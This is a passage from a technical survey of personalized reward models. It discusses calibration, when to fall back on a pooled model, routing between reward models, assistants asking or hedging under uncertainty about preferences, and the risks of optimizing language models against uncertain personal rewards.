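The PRISM result is clear, but the increase in the bottom row is much smaller than the variation between runs, so it's best read as no improvement.

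The log-loss shows how overconfident these models are. Always predicting 50% gives a log-loss of 0.693. The pooled model scored 0.686 on PRISM, which is barely better, and 0.757 and 0.728 in the two TL;DR settings, which is worse. VRF scored 0.635 on PRISM and 0.686 and 0.720 on TL;DR. In the second TL;DR setting, both models predicted about 60% of choices correctly, but a developer who needed probabilities would have done better by assuming 50% every time.

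These results don't show that VRF can identify the raters it has estimated badly. Dividing all of the pooled model's rewards by one well-chosen constant is a standard way to reduce overconfidence, and it might achieve much of the same improvement without any information about individual raters. A model can also be well calibrated on average but poorly calibrated for particular raters. If it makes the same number of predictions for two raters, all with 70% confidence, and is right 90% of the time for one and 50% for the other, it is perfectly calibrated across the two.

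VRF produces an uncertainty score for each rater, the average standard deviation of the encoder's estimate. In a case study of four PRISM raters, the score was higher for a consistent rater with three comparisons than for a consistent rater with 19. Between two raters with ten comparisons each, it was higher for the one whose choices reflected more varied tastes. A useful score should behave this way, but four raters are too few to tell how often this one does.

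The researchers also sorted the unseen PRISM raters into three groups by this score. In all three groups, VRF beat every method it was compared with, including the pooled model. So the score didn't identify a group for which the pooled model would have worked better.

### When to fall back on the pooled model

A developer can use the pooled model for a new rater until there is enough evidence to estimate personal weights. This is often reasonable because most people share many preferences. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests reward models on individual tastes, finds that models without the person's profile still score above chance, and attributes this to the overlap between personal and general preferences.

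Deciding when to switch is much harder. Suppose personal weights are two points more accurate than the pooled model for one rater, and the two models disagree on 10% of pairs. The personal weights are then right in 60% of the disagreements. Distinguishing 60% from 50% by two standard errors takes about 100 disagreements, or about 1,000 comparisons. When gains are as small as those on real data, a new rater's own choices are too few to show whether personalization works for that rater.

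The developer therefore has to choose the switching point using many earlier raters, by holding some of them out, adapting to them as if they were new, and finding the number of comparisons at which personal weights start to do better on average. That number depends on the population. It was between five and ten for the simulated raters of Barreto and colleagues, but Eldagla and colleagues found no gain even at 50 comparisons for the real people in Community Alignment.

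A prior centred on the population's average weights needs no single switching point, because its influence fades gradually and separately for each direction of taste.

Another option is to choose between models for each prompt. Wu and Lu (2026), in *Reward Model Routing in Alignment*, train a router that first estimates the reliability of several reward models from preference data. Later, while the language model trains, the router uses Thompson sampling to pick one reward model per prompt and updates its estimates from the results. Thompson sampling draws a plausible reliability for each candidate at random and takes the highest, so uncertain candidates still get tried. The method beat single reward models and averages of several on tests of reasoning and instruction following. The candidates could include a personal model and a pooled one, but Wu and Lu didn't test the method on individual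 raters.

### Asking, hedging and abstaining

An assistant that is unsure of someone's taste can also ask or offer alternatives. Dey, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, had three annotators choose among replies that used different strategies for each of 500 dialogues in five languages. The annotators chose the reply that acted on a preference 90.4% of the time when the preference was well established, but only 8.5% of the time when the evidence for it was uncertain. In the uncertain cases, they mostly chose replies that asked for information (27.0%), checked that the preference still held (28.4%) or offered options without committing to one (26.6%).

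Eight language models behaved differently. Under uncertainty, they mainly acted on the old preference in 59% of their replies and used a strategy that people found acceptable in only 37%. When they picked from four ready-made replies, they chose an acceptable one 82% of the time. When Dey and colleagues told them which strategy to use, they carried it out in 95% of cases, so the weak step was choosing a strategy unprompted.

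The study concerns preferences that people mention in conversation, so it doesn't test uncertainty about reward weights. But if two plausible weight vectors favour different answers, the assistant can hedge by showing both, and the rater's pick becomes another comparison. The assistant can stop asking when the remaining uncertainty would no longer change which answer it gives.

Rewarding a model for abstaining doesn't teach it when to abstain. In an experiment on personalized models, *Omni-Persona* (2026) reduced the reward for correct abstention and the penalty for needless abstention. The model abstained less often but got no better at distinguishing questions it could answer from those it couldn't.

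### Optimizing against an uncertain reward

Errors in the weights matter more once a developer uses the reward to train or steer a language model, because optimization favors answers with high estimated rewards, including those that score high because of an error. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) explains that training on an imperfect reward can eventually lower the true reward. *One Adapts to Any* warns that the danger is greater for personal rewards, which are estimated from little and often narrow feedback, but its experiments only test how well choices are predicted.

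*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves that a reward model can rank all answers correctly and still make training arbitrarily slow, if the answers that the language model currently writes get nearly the same reward. With personal weights, how much these rewards differ depends partly on the length of w. A ridge penalty shortens w most for raters with few comparisons, so the language models trained for them also change most slowly. This caution is useful when a rater's weights are poorly estimated, but slow training can be a handicap for a well-estimated rater who makes inconsistent choices.

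*To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) finds that reward models learned from different people vary substantially in how easy they are to optimize against. Its method, CurriPO, optimizes a language model for one person's reward, saves the result, and then selects another person's reward to continue with. *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (2025) shows that accuracy on finished answers fails as a way to choose reward models that steer a language model while it writes, since they must also guide the choice of each next piece of text.

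One remedy for uncertain weights is to subtract a multiple of s from each answer's predicted advantage over a default answer. Suppose two candidates differ from the default by (1, 1) and (4, −2). Our rater's estimated weights give both an advantage of 1.18. Subtracting one standard deviation leaves 0.06 for the first and −1.49 for the second, so the system would choose the first. If the second were the only candidate, the system would keep the default. This protects a rater who has made too few comparisons, but not one whose weights change with the subject, because the posterior can be narrow but centered on the wrong weights.
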